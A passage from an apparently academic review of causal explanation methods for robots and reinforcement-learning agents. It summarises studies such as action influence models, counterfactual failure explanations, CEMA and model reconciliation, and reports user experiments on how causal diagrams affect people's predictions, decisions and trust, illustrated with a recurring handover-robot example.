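Swapping the answers would mislead the worker. The robot didn't hand over the part because the glove was hidden, but the glove must also be hidden for the robot to put the part down, so showing it would never get the part into the tray. The empty tray appears in neither answer because it doesn't need to change. If the tray were full, the second answer would have to include that.

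People often leave the foil unsaid. A worker with an outstretched hand probably means "rather than hand it to me", while a technician worried about the arm's motors may mean "rather than put it down". A robot that can't tell which foil the person means should ask, or answer for both.

The robot can also cite earlier causes. The glove is out of sight because of where the crate stands and where the engineers mounted the camera. According to Miller's review, people choose among causes partly by how abnormal each one is and whether somebody could control it. The crate is unusual and the worker can move it, so it is the better cause to mention, even though it belongs to the environment graph.

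Choosing causes that people find natural is risky, though, because the real basis for a decision can be unconvincing. Sakai and Nagai point out that a diagnosis of influenza based on a scraped knee would convince nobody, even if the knee really was an important basis for the diagnosis. A program that picked the most convincing cause might well go back to answering "You were not ready," so it should choose only among causes that have passed the tests for faithfulness.

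### Keeping both ends of the chain

One way to shorten an explanation is to leave out the middle of the causal chain. Madumal, Miller and colleagues do this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020) with an action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labeled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each set of actions that affects it. In StarCraft II, for example, building a supply depot changes the number of depots through one equation, and building a barracks changes the number of barracks through another.

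The researchers draw the graph by hand. For StarCraft II, it has nine state variables and four actions. The program then fits the equations while the agent trains, by regression on the agent's record of states, actions and rewards.

A complete explanation of an action follows the arrows from the action's first effect to the rewards and lists every variable on the way. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the first effect, the rewards, and the variables immediately before the rewards. Suppose handing over a part puts it in the worker's hand, which lets the worker mount it, which lets the worker close the gearbox, which adds to the day's output. The complete explanation lists all four effects, while the minimal one leaves out the mounting: "So that you have the part, because closing the gearbox adds to today's output." Madumal and colleagues include the variables just before the reward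 because a reward is only a number, which means little to a person.

To answer a "why not" question, the program works out two chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the foil, the action the person asks about instead. The foil's chain uses the conditions under which the foil would have been the best choice. The program then keeps only the values that differ between the chains. In one example, a person asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model implies that it would choose the barracks if it had three. No other values differ, so the answer is that building a depot gives the agent more depots, which serves its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The generated sentence leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, although they would help a person predict when the agent will switch to building a barracks.

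Like Yu and colleagues' causal chains, these explanations describe what an action is good for, which may not be why the agent chose it. Madumal and colleagues tested the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. The best accuracy was 94.7 per cent in StarCraft II, 72.1 per cent in a lunar lander and 56.9 per cent for a walking robot, whose continuous movements the method handled poorly. Low accuracy suggests that the graph doesn't fit the agent, though the graph may still be wrong about the agent even when accuracy is high.

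The explanations were also tested on 120 people, recruited online and divided equally into four groups. Everybody watched clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group saw no explanations, and another saw statements about which variable an action was likely to increase. The third saw standard causal explanations, and the fourth saw causal explanations with extra detail about the individual actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

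| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, standard | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The standard causal explanations led to significantly higher scores than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than statements about relevant variables (p = 0.034). Participants made about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with the standard explanations, compared with about 4.2 with no explanation. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097), but it was not significantly worse than the standard version either, so the study doesn't establish that extra detail hurts.

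Participants rated the standard causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the statements about relevant variables. Their ratings of how well they understood and their trust in the agent did not differ significantly. The better predictions are therefore the strongest result, though predicting a recorded game is quite different from working beside a robot.

### The nearest state that would have worked

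A worker who has just watched a robot drop something usually wants to know why the robot failed instead of succeeding. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) look for the smallest change that would have led to success. In their first task, a robot stacks one cube on another. The designers define six variables: the upper cube's sideways offset, its forward or backward offset, the height of the drop, the colour of each cube, and whether the upper cube ends up on top.

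The robot first needs a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated 20,000 attempts with randomly chosen offsets, heights and colours, so no hidden common cause could connect these values to the outcome. A structure-learning algorithm drew arrows to success from both offsets and the height, but not from the colours.

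After a failure, the program divides each variable's range into intervals and starts from the intervals in which the failure occurred. It tries every change of a single variable by one interval, then combinations of two such changes, and so on, until it reaches a state whose predicted chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. Because the search is breadth-first, the state it finds requires the fewest changes. The explanation names the variables that changed.

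In one case, the robot dropped the cube from 5 cm, 1.5 cm off to one side. The predicted chance of success was 58 per cent. Lowering the drop by one interval raised it to 91 per cent, and moving the cube one interval towards the centre raised it to 98 per cent. Either change was enough, and the program reported that the cube was "stacked too high" only because it tried the height first. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that a failure can have several correct explanations. If the explanation is for a person, it would make sense for the program to start with the variables that are easiest to correct.

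The second task was to drop a ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass, with 800,000 simulated attempts. The algorithm found four arrows but couldn't determine their directions, so the researchers set them by hand.

They then compared the simulated predictions with results from real robots. For the cubes, two robots each made five attempts at 36 combinations of offset and height. The predicted success rates matched the measured ones with an average accuracy of 70 per cent for the cubes and 72 per cent for the ball. These figures measure how well the predicted probabilities carried over from the simulator, not how many of the explanations were right. Nobody tested the explanations on users.

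The mismatch could still affect the explanations. For the cubes, predictions and results differed most at greater drop heights, where the real robots began to fail at lower heights than predicted, around 2 or 3.5 cm. In the case above, the suggested lower drop was between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, so an operator who followed the advice might see the cube fall again.

This method explains why an action failed, not why the robot chose it. At the bench, it could show the worker that a part fell because the robot let go too high, but not why the robot waited.

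### Reading the causes off the control program

Explaining a decision with the same kind of search requires a decision graph. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) derives one from the robot's control software. Its first system was a robot in a public space that decided whether to start interacting with passersby. The robot estimated each person's engagement from features such as distance and gaze direction, and based its decision on those features. The causal model follows these steps, and adds or removes part of the graph whenever someone arrives or leaves.

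The program searches this model for a change that would have led to a different decision and puts the result into a fixed template. At the bench, the explanation would be "I waited because I could not see your glove. If I had seen it, I would have handed you the part." In a study with members of the public, the system produced explanations in real time.

For longer tasks, Love and colleagues use behaviour trees, which are control programs that arrange checks and actions in a branching structure. The rule with the glove, the tray and the 30 seconds could be one. Their method automatically builds the causal model from the tree's structure and a causal model of the surroundings that people supply. It then fills in the values from the robot's memory of what happened. This lets the robot cite an earlier decision as a cause of a later one. The researchers report that the explanations were accurate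 in a simulation of a robot that leads cognitive exercises.

This approach largely avoids the problem of several graphs passing the same test, because engineers wrote the program that makes the decision. But the graph covers only what is written in the program. If a neural network calculates g, the program can report that g was 0, but not that the network was responding to yellow.

Love and colleagues also use a language model to choose which explanation module should answer a question. In a home-assistance setting, it chose the right module in 99.4 per cent of cases, though this figure does not measure whether the answers were true. Explanations were more accurate when a language model reworded the causal model's explanation than when a language model wrote the whole explanation.

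The current system can't yet handle uncertainty or mistaken beliefs, which are left to future work. For example, a robot that took a patient's concentration for frustration should be able to say, "I thought you were frustrated," so that the patient can correct it.

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) describes a program that puts causal explanations into words. In one example, it explains why a man called Hans has poor mobility. The program compares each of his measurements with the average and checks whether each arrow in the graph has a positive or negative effect. It uses "because" for a cause that contributes to his poor mobility and "although" for one that works against it. The resulting explanation is that Hans's mobility is poor because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, although he eats well. For events that unfold over time, a single sentence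 would become too tangled, so the program builds a tree of short sentences, one for each variable it explains.

An "although" clause is useful at the bench because it lets the robot acknowledge conditions that are already met, as in "I have not put the part down because I have held it for only 12 seconds, although the tray is empty." But this method uses the average as its point of comparison, so a person with a different comparison in mind may get the wrong answer. The method also needs a causal graph to start from.

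CausalXRL, the system for explaining agents that play MicroRTS, narrows the graph by situation instead. Zhang and colleagues supplement their graph of whole games with a local graph for a given state of play. A person can ask, for instance, how more barracks for the agent would affect the enemy's number of heavy units, and follow the arrows between them. The local graph leaves out influences that don't matter at that moment, but the person still has to find the relevant path because the graph isn't built around a contrast.

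### Causes from simulated alternatives

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a fixed causal graph is a poor fit for traffic. It would have to include the states, actions and rewards of many vehicles, and somebody would have to rebuild it as they moved. Their system, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate what might happen next. It works in three steps:

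1. Go back to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many possible continuations from there. The driving tests used 100.
3. Find out what distinguishes the continuations in which the action occurs from those in which it doesn't.

The third step gives two kinds of answer. CEMA explains an action's purpose by comparing average rewards, such as travel time and collisions, between the two groups. It explains the circumstances that led to the action by training a simple classifier to predict the action from features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", then ranking the features by their weight.

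In one scenario, a self-driving car changes lanes and a passenger asks why. CEMA's answer is that changing lanes will shorten the journey. If the passenger asks why it is faster, the answer is that the vehicle ahead will be slower, and if they ask again, that this vehicle will brake and turn right. Each answer gives one step in the chain of causes, so the passenger can decide how far back to trace it. For a contrastive question, which asks why the car did one thing rather than another, CEMA compares simulations of what the car did with simulations of the alternative. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic to 20 vehicles, with 180 features to choose from.

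In the driving tests, the car's planner chooses actions by simulating possible futures, and CEMA uses the planner's predictions of other vehicles, so CEMA's answers have a good chance of being faithful. For a robot that makes decisions in some other way, the simulations would only show which circumstances tend to accompany an action.

CEMA doesn't need a graph, but it still depends on people choosing the right features, as the handover robot shows. In 100 simulated handovers at the usual rates, the worker is ready in 50, and the robot releases the part in 40 of those and in 10 of the other 50. If the list of features includes readiness but not the glove, readiness predicts the release well and CEMA would report it as the cause. If the glove were also on the list, it would predict every release perfectly and rank first.

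Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words, then had 200 others rate a mixture of these explanations and CEMA's. The raters scored CEMA's significantly higher when they couldn't tell which were which, but there was no significant difference when bold type marked CEMA's explanations.

People who had read the explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than people who had not yet read any. But only 5 of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, so the average increase can't be credited to CEMA alone. Trust rose more among people who rated CEMA's explanations highly, although people inclined to trust the car may also have tended to like its explanations.

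### Telling people only what they don't know

Two people can ask the same question with the same foil and need different answers. A new worker who thinks the robot judges readiness needs to hear that it looks for a glove. An experienced worker already knows this but may not have noticed that the crate blocks the camera.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, make this idea precise for robots that plan. The robot has a model of the task, and the person has a picture of that model, which may be wrong. The robot's plan looks strange when it is the cheapest plan in the robot's model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's picture. It is complete if, in the corrected picture M̂, the cost of the plan π equals the lowest possible cost:

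C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

The explanation is contrastive because it shows the person that no alternative would be better. It is also selective if the program looks for the fewest corrections needed to show this.

Their example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. The person doesn't know this and expects the robot to pick up a block and simply drive off. The person's picture differs from the robot's model in three ways:

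- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered body.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the body.

The first fact alone explains why the robot tucks in its arm before moving, so it is the shortest complete explanation. But if the person later learns the second fact and not the third, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. Telling them the first and third facts at the start would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it, and note that such explanations usually need more detail.

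A busy coworker may prefer the short explanation, while someone who will work with the robot for years may benefit more from the longer one. Finding either can take a lot of computation, since n differences give 2^n possible sets of corrections.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be several shortest explanations, and that users don't value them equally even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting corrections is therefore not enough to choose between them.

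The method also assumes that the robot knows how the person pictures the task and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to learn the person's picture. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that doesn't require the robot to guess what the person believes. It turns the person's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem, such as "the plan must put the part down now", so the planner can work out the consequences of the foil.

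Corrections can also mislead, because each one moves the person towards the robot's model, even where the robot is wrong. Suppose a planning robot wrongly treats a dark lamp as a sign that the worker isn't ready. Telling the worker this is helpful if they take it as a fact about the robot, but harmful if they take it as a fact about the bench. The explanation therefore has to be worded as a fact about the robot, for example "I treat a dark lamp as a sign that you are not ready." Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a further conversation in which the person corrects the robot's model.

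Sakai and Nagai set out a broader list of what a robot needs in order to explain itself. As Marfil and colleagues summarise it, there are four requirements:

1. The robot makes its decisions in terms that a person can interpret.
2. The robot can estimate the person's own model and predict what the person would do.
3. The robot can work out what information would let the person predict its plan.
4. The robot can present that information in a form the person understands.

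A causal graph with named nodes helps with the first requirement, and Marfil and colleagues list causal graphs among the ways to meet it. The selection methods address the third, and templates and language models address the fourth. The second is the least developed in these systems. Madumal and colleagues assume that the system knows nothing about what the person believes, while Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it knows all of it. A practical robot would know some of it. For example, it might remember that it told this worker about the glove yesterday.

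### If the variables were learned

Almost all of these methods start from variables that people chose.

| Method | Where the variables come from | Where the arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers |
| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro | Experiment designers | Simulated trials, with some directions set by hand |
| Love and colleagues | The robot's control program | The program's structure and human knowledge |
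| Zhang and colleagues | Experts | Estimates from replayed games |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Researchers | No fixed graph |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | A written planning model | The same planning model |

The robot systems that Marfil and colleagues tabulate from the wider field also rely mostly on structures that people write, such as planning languages, behaviour trees and ontologies.

Like CausalXRL's graph, explanations built on variables chosen by people leave out any cause that nobody listed. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro suspect that the real plate in their experiment was less flat than the simulated one, but their model has no variable for flatness. If the ball bounced off a warped plate, the search would still look for the nearest success using only the model's variables, and might report that the plate was too small. Variables learned from camera images or from the robot's own network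 might include the missing cause.

But learned variables would also change what counts as a short explanation, so a rule that prefers the fewest changes would give sensible explanations only if the variables were sensible. In another of the stacking failures, the cube was too far to the left and too far to the back. A learned representation might combine these two causes into a single variable for the distance from the centre. It might equally mix position with height, so that correcting the height alone would require changing several variables.

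The search would also become harder. With 400 yes-or-no variables, there are 400 ways to change one of them, 79,800 ways to change two and about 10.6 million ways to change three.

The nearest change might also be one that nobody can make. Suppose g has to rise from 0.4 to 0.6 before the robot releases a part. The worker can't change g directly inside the network, so a useful answer has to connect it to something at the bench, such as the crate, the lighting or how much of the glove is showing. This requires arrows from the environment to g. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro didn't have to solve this problem because their simulator could set each physical variable directly.

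The program would also need to translate the person's question. It has to find the learned variables that correspond to the worker's wording of a foil, such as "rather than reach towards my left hand". A misleading variable name could then cause one error when the robot interprets the question and another when it answers. Model reconciliation would be even harder, because it compares two models written in the same language. If a learned variable has no counterpart in the worker's picture of the robot, somebody has to teach the worker what the variable means before that picture can be corrected.

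In the near term, learned variables may be more useful for checking the lists that people write. Suppose an engineer has listed "hand visible", "tray empty" and "seconds held" for the handover robot. All three have the same values in two recordings, but the robot releases the part to a gloved hand in the first and doesn't release it to a bare hand in the second. If changing an internal variable in the second recording makes the robot let go, the list is missing something, and the engineer can stage more scenes to find out what it is. Once the engineer had added "yellow glove in view" to the list, an ordinary search could give the right answer, and the worker would never have to see the learned variable.

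## Whether causal explanations help people work with the agent

Suppose the robot correctly answers the worker, "I could not see your glove." This explanation may help the worker predict when the robot will wait, choose a better remedy, rely on the robot only when that is warranted, or finish more gearboxes. Studies often conflate these four outcomes, although an explanation can improve one and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

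### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Researchers measure how well people predict an agent's actions by describing a situation and asking what the agent will do. They may also ask whether changing one detail would change the action, or which feature influenced the action most. Madumal and colleagues measured prediction in their StarCraft II study and found that causal explanations improved it.

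Predicting what the robot will do doesn't guarantee a good decision. A worker who has often seen the robot wait behind crates may predict its behavior perfectly and still wrongly call an electrician. Researchers measure decisions by setting a problem with a known best answer and counting how many people choose it.

Trust is harder to measure, because more of it is not always better. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 handovers and can overrule the robot, whose choice matches the worker's readiness in 80 of them. Accepting every choice gives 80 correct outcomes. Overruling 20 choices at random gives 68 on average, and overruling exactly the 20 mistakes gives 100. In both of the last two cases, the supervisor agrees with the robot 80 per cent of the time, so researchers can't use the overall rate of agreement to tell good judgement from guesswork. They have to measure separately how often people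 follow the agent when it is right and when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance.

Team performance is what the person and the agent achieve together. In an experiment for *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), participants built a specified house in the video game Minecraft with a software partner that put extra resources in a chest for them. While they played, some saw a decision tree that explained the partner's behaviour. The researchers timed the task, which is a demanding test of an explanation because the time people spend reading it is included. At the bench, an explanation that takes 3 seconds to read at every handover adds 30 seconds over ten handovers. If it saves 20 seconds at one of them, the team is 10 seconds slower overall, even though the worker understands the robot better.

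### When an explanation can add knowledge

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) worked out when an explanation can give people information beyond the agent's action. For a situation X, let f(X) be the right answer and g(X) the machine's answer, and let z(X) be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the bench example, f is "release if the worker is ready", g is "release if a glove is in view", and z is 1 when the robot makes a mistake.

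An explanation derived from the agent's model, g, can help people predict an action they haven't seen yet. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't help them judge whether an action they have already seen was right unless they know something about the task. The explanation describes how the agent chose the action and contains no independent information about which action is right.

They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the machine connects this string of symbols with sport, but it can't tell whether the connection is sensible, as human readers can because they know what basketball is. In the same way, a supervisor who hears "I released the part because I saw a yellow glove" has good reason to overrule the robot if a spare glove is hanging on the hook.

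An explanation can also teach people something they did not know. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, which few readers would have guessed. The fakes were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent reviews tend to leave out details such as the street.

The proof assumes that the machine's answer already makes the best use of everything in g. This fails for the planning version of the handover robot, which waits even when the worker is 60 per cent likely to be ready, because dropping a part is worse than a delay. A supervisor who sees only that the robot waited might infer that the worker wasn't ready, but would infer that the worker probably was ready if also shown the 60 per cent estimate.

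Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on the role of prior knowledge. They asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a machine's prediction, and the feature that had supposedly mattered most to that prediction. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the machine 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names (p < 0.001).

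The content of the explanation had a smaller effect. Seventy participants who saw the real names believed that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income. They agreed with 91 per cent of one set of predictions when the explanation cited education. Agreement fell to 84 per cent (p = 0.017) when the explanation for the same predictions cited age in a way that made little sense, such as attributing a high income to youth.

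Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement with unnamed features as overreliance. This goes slightly beyond their data, since they constructed the profiles and predictions themselves and measured whether people agreed, not whether they were right to agree. But people who can't tell what a feature means have little basis for objecting to it.

### Causal diagrams in familiar and unfamiliar decisions

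Prior knowledge can also make causal explanations less helpful. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, gave US residents multiple-choice questions online. One question was about a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight, a topic most people have opinions about. Another was about a man with type 2 diabetes who wants to avoid insulin injections. Some participants saw only the question, and others also saw a small diagram of the relevant causes. The table shows how many chose the best answer. The diabetes results include only people without the disease.

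| Question | Without a diagram | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated with new participants | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, repeated with new participants | 66.9% | 86.6% |

All four differences are statistically significant. The diagram roughly doubled the odds of a wrong answer in the first weight experiment, which had 1,718 participants, and nearly tripled the odds of a right answer in the first diabetes experiment. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident also fell on weight, from 83 to 70 per cent, and rose on diabetes, from 42 to 69 per cent.

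The evidence that causal explanations harm experts is weak. Only 23 people in the first diabetes experiment had type 2 diabetes. Eight of the 13 who saw no diagram answered correctly, as did five of the 10 who saw one, which is not a significant difference. On a later question about retirement savings, causal information reduced accuracy from 70 to 58 per cent, but the size of the drop did not depend significantly on people's experience or on how much they thought they knew. The evidence that causal explanations help novices is not conclusive either. On a different diabetes question in that experiment, causal information made no significant difference for people without diabetes.

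The weight result also depends on which answers count as mistakes. Zheng and colleagues treated "maintain a healthy diet" as the right advice because diet was the most direct cause. The share of people who recommended a weekend walk rose from 9 per cent without the diagram to 14.5 per cent with it. Some of those people may have made a defensible choice among several causes.

Participants could read the diagrams. When asked about switches that control an imaginary conveyor belt, 92 per cent of those who saw a diagram answered correctly. People seem to have difficulty when they combine a diagram with what they already believe.

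*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 337 people answered four questions about health and money and explained their choices. Accuracy was 62 per cent without causal information, 50 per cent with a causal diagram and 54 per cent with the same information as text. Besides the information they were shown, participants considered side effects, their own preferences and how hard the advice would be to follow. Those who relied entirely on their own knowledge or entirely on the information provided did best, while those who had to reconcile the two had more trouble.

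An experienced worker at the bench may also have to reconcile the graph with an existing belief. After 500 handovers, the worker may be sure that the robot watches for readiness. A graph that includes a glove partly fits that belief, because a ready worker usually shows a glove, so the worker might treat the glove as a detail and keep the old belief. An explanation that addresses the conflict directly may work better: "I look for a yellow glove. I can't tell whether you are ready." Kleinberg and colleagues did not test such wording, so this is only a guess.

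### How much of a graph people can use

The difficulty may also arise because people can't tell which part of a diagram matters for their decision. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested this in *Less is more* by varying how much of a causal model people saw. One version showed only the causes relevant to the best answer, another added two nodes and two arrows, and the complex version showed the whole model, which had 12 nodes for most topics. The table gives the share of best answers.

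| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant causes only | Two extra nodes | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68% | 84% | not tested | 68% |
| Twelve everyday topics, 300 people | 59% | 73% | not tested | 60% |
| Same topics, 400 people | 54% | 75% | 63% | 59% |

People did no better with the complex diagrams than with no diagram. More surprisingly, adding two nodes to a simple diagram removed most of its benefit (p = 0.009), even though Kleinberg and Marsh had chosen nodes that should, if anything, have helped people rule out a wrong answer.

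The diagram's size alone doesn't explain this. In another experiment on the same twelve topics, accuracy was 81 per cent when the relevant path in the complex diagram was coloured orange, compared with 65 per cent without the colour. On the body-weight questions, however, highlighting the path was significantly better than the plain complex diagram but not significantly better than no diagram. It made no significant difference on a made-up problem about dancing aliens.

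These results support giving the worker one or two causes instead of the full decision graph. But the experimenters knew the best answer when they chose which causes to show, so a simple diagram revealed part of the answer. A robot can choose causes this way only if it knows what the person is trying to decide. If it picks the wrong foil, a short, clear explanation could easily lead the worker to the wrong remedy.

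The causes included in an explanation can also change what people do when there is no single right answer. In one question, a man wanted to lose weight, and food advertisements influenced his diet, which in turn influenced his weight. Without a diagram, 96 per cent of people gave advice about his diet and 1 per cent suggested skipping the advertisements. When they saw only the three-node chain, 55 per cent chose diet and 44 per cent chose advertisements. With the complex diagram, 85 per cent chose diet and 12 per cent chose advertisements. If a robot traces its waiting back to the crate, the worker may therefore move the crate when holding the glove a little higher would have been quicker.

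### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

People who rate an explanation usually can't see the computation behind it, so they could give a high rating to an unfaithful one, such as "You were not ready", that leaves the worker unable to predict what the robot will do.

Experiments that measured both opinions and performance also give reason to doubt that people who rate an explanation as helpful make better decisions. In Zheng and colleagues' first weight experiment, 81 per cent of the people who called the diagram helpful answered correctly, compared with 87 per cent of those who said it had not affected their answer. The difference was not significant.

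Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information they wanted for each topic. People chose the simple diagram most often (42 per cent of the time) and were most accurate when they did (80 per cent). They chose no diagram 21 per cent of the time, and in those cases they were the most confident on average but the least accurate (65 per cent). Across participants, greater confidence was associated with slightly lower accuracy (r = −0.15). Because people chose their own diagrams, some of these differences may reflect who chose each option rather than the diagrams' effects.

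People can also prefer more detail than they need to make a decision. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied a logic-based program that detects events such as illegal fishing. Their system turned the program's chain of reasoning into a graph and applied up to three rules, each removing one type of information. They showed the resulting explanations to 123 people online and five industry experts, in studies about maritime patrol and weather prediction.

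Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, as long as the system had removed the low-level logical steps. They were most satisfied when the causes fitted together, and less satisfied when an explanation included common knowledge or unnecessary background. The experts did not need the background. Blom and colleagues conclude that the type of causal information matters more than the amount.

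This is consistent with the finding that two extra nodes hurt decisions. Everything in Blom and colleagues' explanations had contributed to the program's conclusion, while the extra nodes in the other experiments were irrelevant to the best answer. But people can like a fuller explanation and still decide better with a shorter one. If a company adjusted its robot's explanations based on workers' ratings, it might keep adding detail without noticing that the workers' decisions had got worse.

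### Robots that need help

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) reports a user study in which non-experts had to understand what had gone wrong with a pick-and-place robot and choose a way to recover. The study compared explanations based on the failed action with explanations that also described its context. Participants chose significantly better recoveries with the context-based explanations than with the action-based ones or the baseline. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) also aim to help users assist a robot after a fault.

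A robot at a workbench might say "I could not hand over the part" or "I could not hand over the part because a crate hides your glove." Only the second sentence gives the worker something to change. Asking people to choose a recovery action is also a better test of an explanation than asking them to rate it, because an explanation that sounds good but gives the wrong cause will lead them to choose the wrong action. This test doesn't measure how long the recovery takes or whether the person trusts the robot appropriately afterwards.

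A causal graph may also help people who never see it. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used one to change how a mobile robot moves. Sixty people followed a robot through a virtual warehouse and rated its competence at intervals, which gave 2,964 eight-second samples. The researchers drew the graph by hand, with arrows to perceived competence from the robot's rotation and its movement relative to the goal. A program estimated the graph's probabilities from the data.

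If the model predicts a low rating, the program looks for a movement with more than a 90 per cent chance of a high rating, using an adapted version of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's search for the nearest success. It considers only combinations of movements that appear more than five times in the data.

The researchers then showed 80 people overhead videos of the original and altered movements. Participants rated how competent they thought the robot seemed to the person following it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 in scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, and from 2.69 to 3.42 in scenes where the original follower had rated the robot highly. Both increases were significant (p < 0.0001).

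The first increase was 1.63 points out of a possible 4, which is substantial. Diehl and colleagues describe it as 83 per cent, which makes it sound larger than it is because the scale starts at 1.

However, a robot that looks more competent may not be more competent. The model left out walls, and in one of the 20 test scenes the altered robot turned and moved towards a wall instead of around it. Participants watched recordings in which the follower's path stayed the same, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real person would have kept up. If a robot's movements look better but its decisions don't improve, people may rely on it too much. For example, a handover arm that moves smoothly towards an abandoned glove would look more capable than one that hesitates, but it would still drop the part.

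### If the graph came from a trained network

None of these experiments showed people a causal graph extracted from a neural network's internal variables. Zheng and colleagues and Kleinberg and Marsh based their diagrams on published guidance, and Diehl and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Blom and colleagues came closest, with graphs of a program's actual reasoning, but that program uses logical rules and facts that people can already read.

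Some lessons probably carry over to extracted graphs. If two irrelevant nodes can make a small diagram unhelpful, a worker will need to see only a small part of one of these graphs. Names are also likely to matter, because a worker told that "feature 212 was high" is in much the same position as the participants who saw "feature A" and agreed with the machine more often.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the effects of errors in the graph. Participants saw diagrams that the researchers regarded as correct and well labelled. An extracted graph might lack an arrow, or label a hand in a yellow glove just "hand". Such errors would most easily mislead people who accept a diagram on an unfamiliar subject, because they have no beliefs that might conflict with it. The gain in confidence that Zheng and colleagues saw on the diabetes question would be harmful if the diagram were wrong.

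Answering a few questions online also differs from working beside a machine for months. Assembly workers are under time pressure with their hands occupied, but they get far more practice than study participants. If most explanations are obvious, workers may learn to ignore them and miss an important one.

A direct test could compare four groups of workers at the handover bench. One group would get no explanation, the second would hear "You were not ready" whenever the robot waited, the third would get answers from a graph that experts wrote, and the fourth would get answers from an extracted graph. The second group would show how much of any benefit comes from hearing a plausible reason, even if it is false.

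The researchers could test how well workers predict the robot's behavior in scenes where the glove and the worker's readiness don't go together, such as a ready worker with bare hands or a glove on a hook. To test decisions, they could hide the glove and see whether workers move the crate or report a broken lamp. To measure trust, they could let workers overrule the robot and count separately how often they overrule its correct and incorrect choices. They could measure the team's performance by counting the parts mounted and dropped per shift.

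Such a test would need more people than most factories can spare. With one answer per person, each group would need about 290 workers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 70 to 80 per cent. Fewer would be needed if each worker judged many scenes. The test should also run for several weeks, because workers in the group without explanations might discover the glove rule. If they did, the explanation's main benefit would be preventing dropped parts and idle minutes until then.
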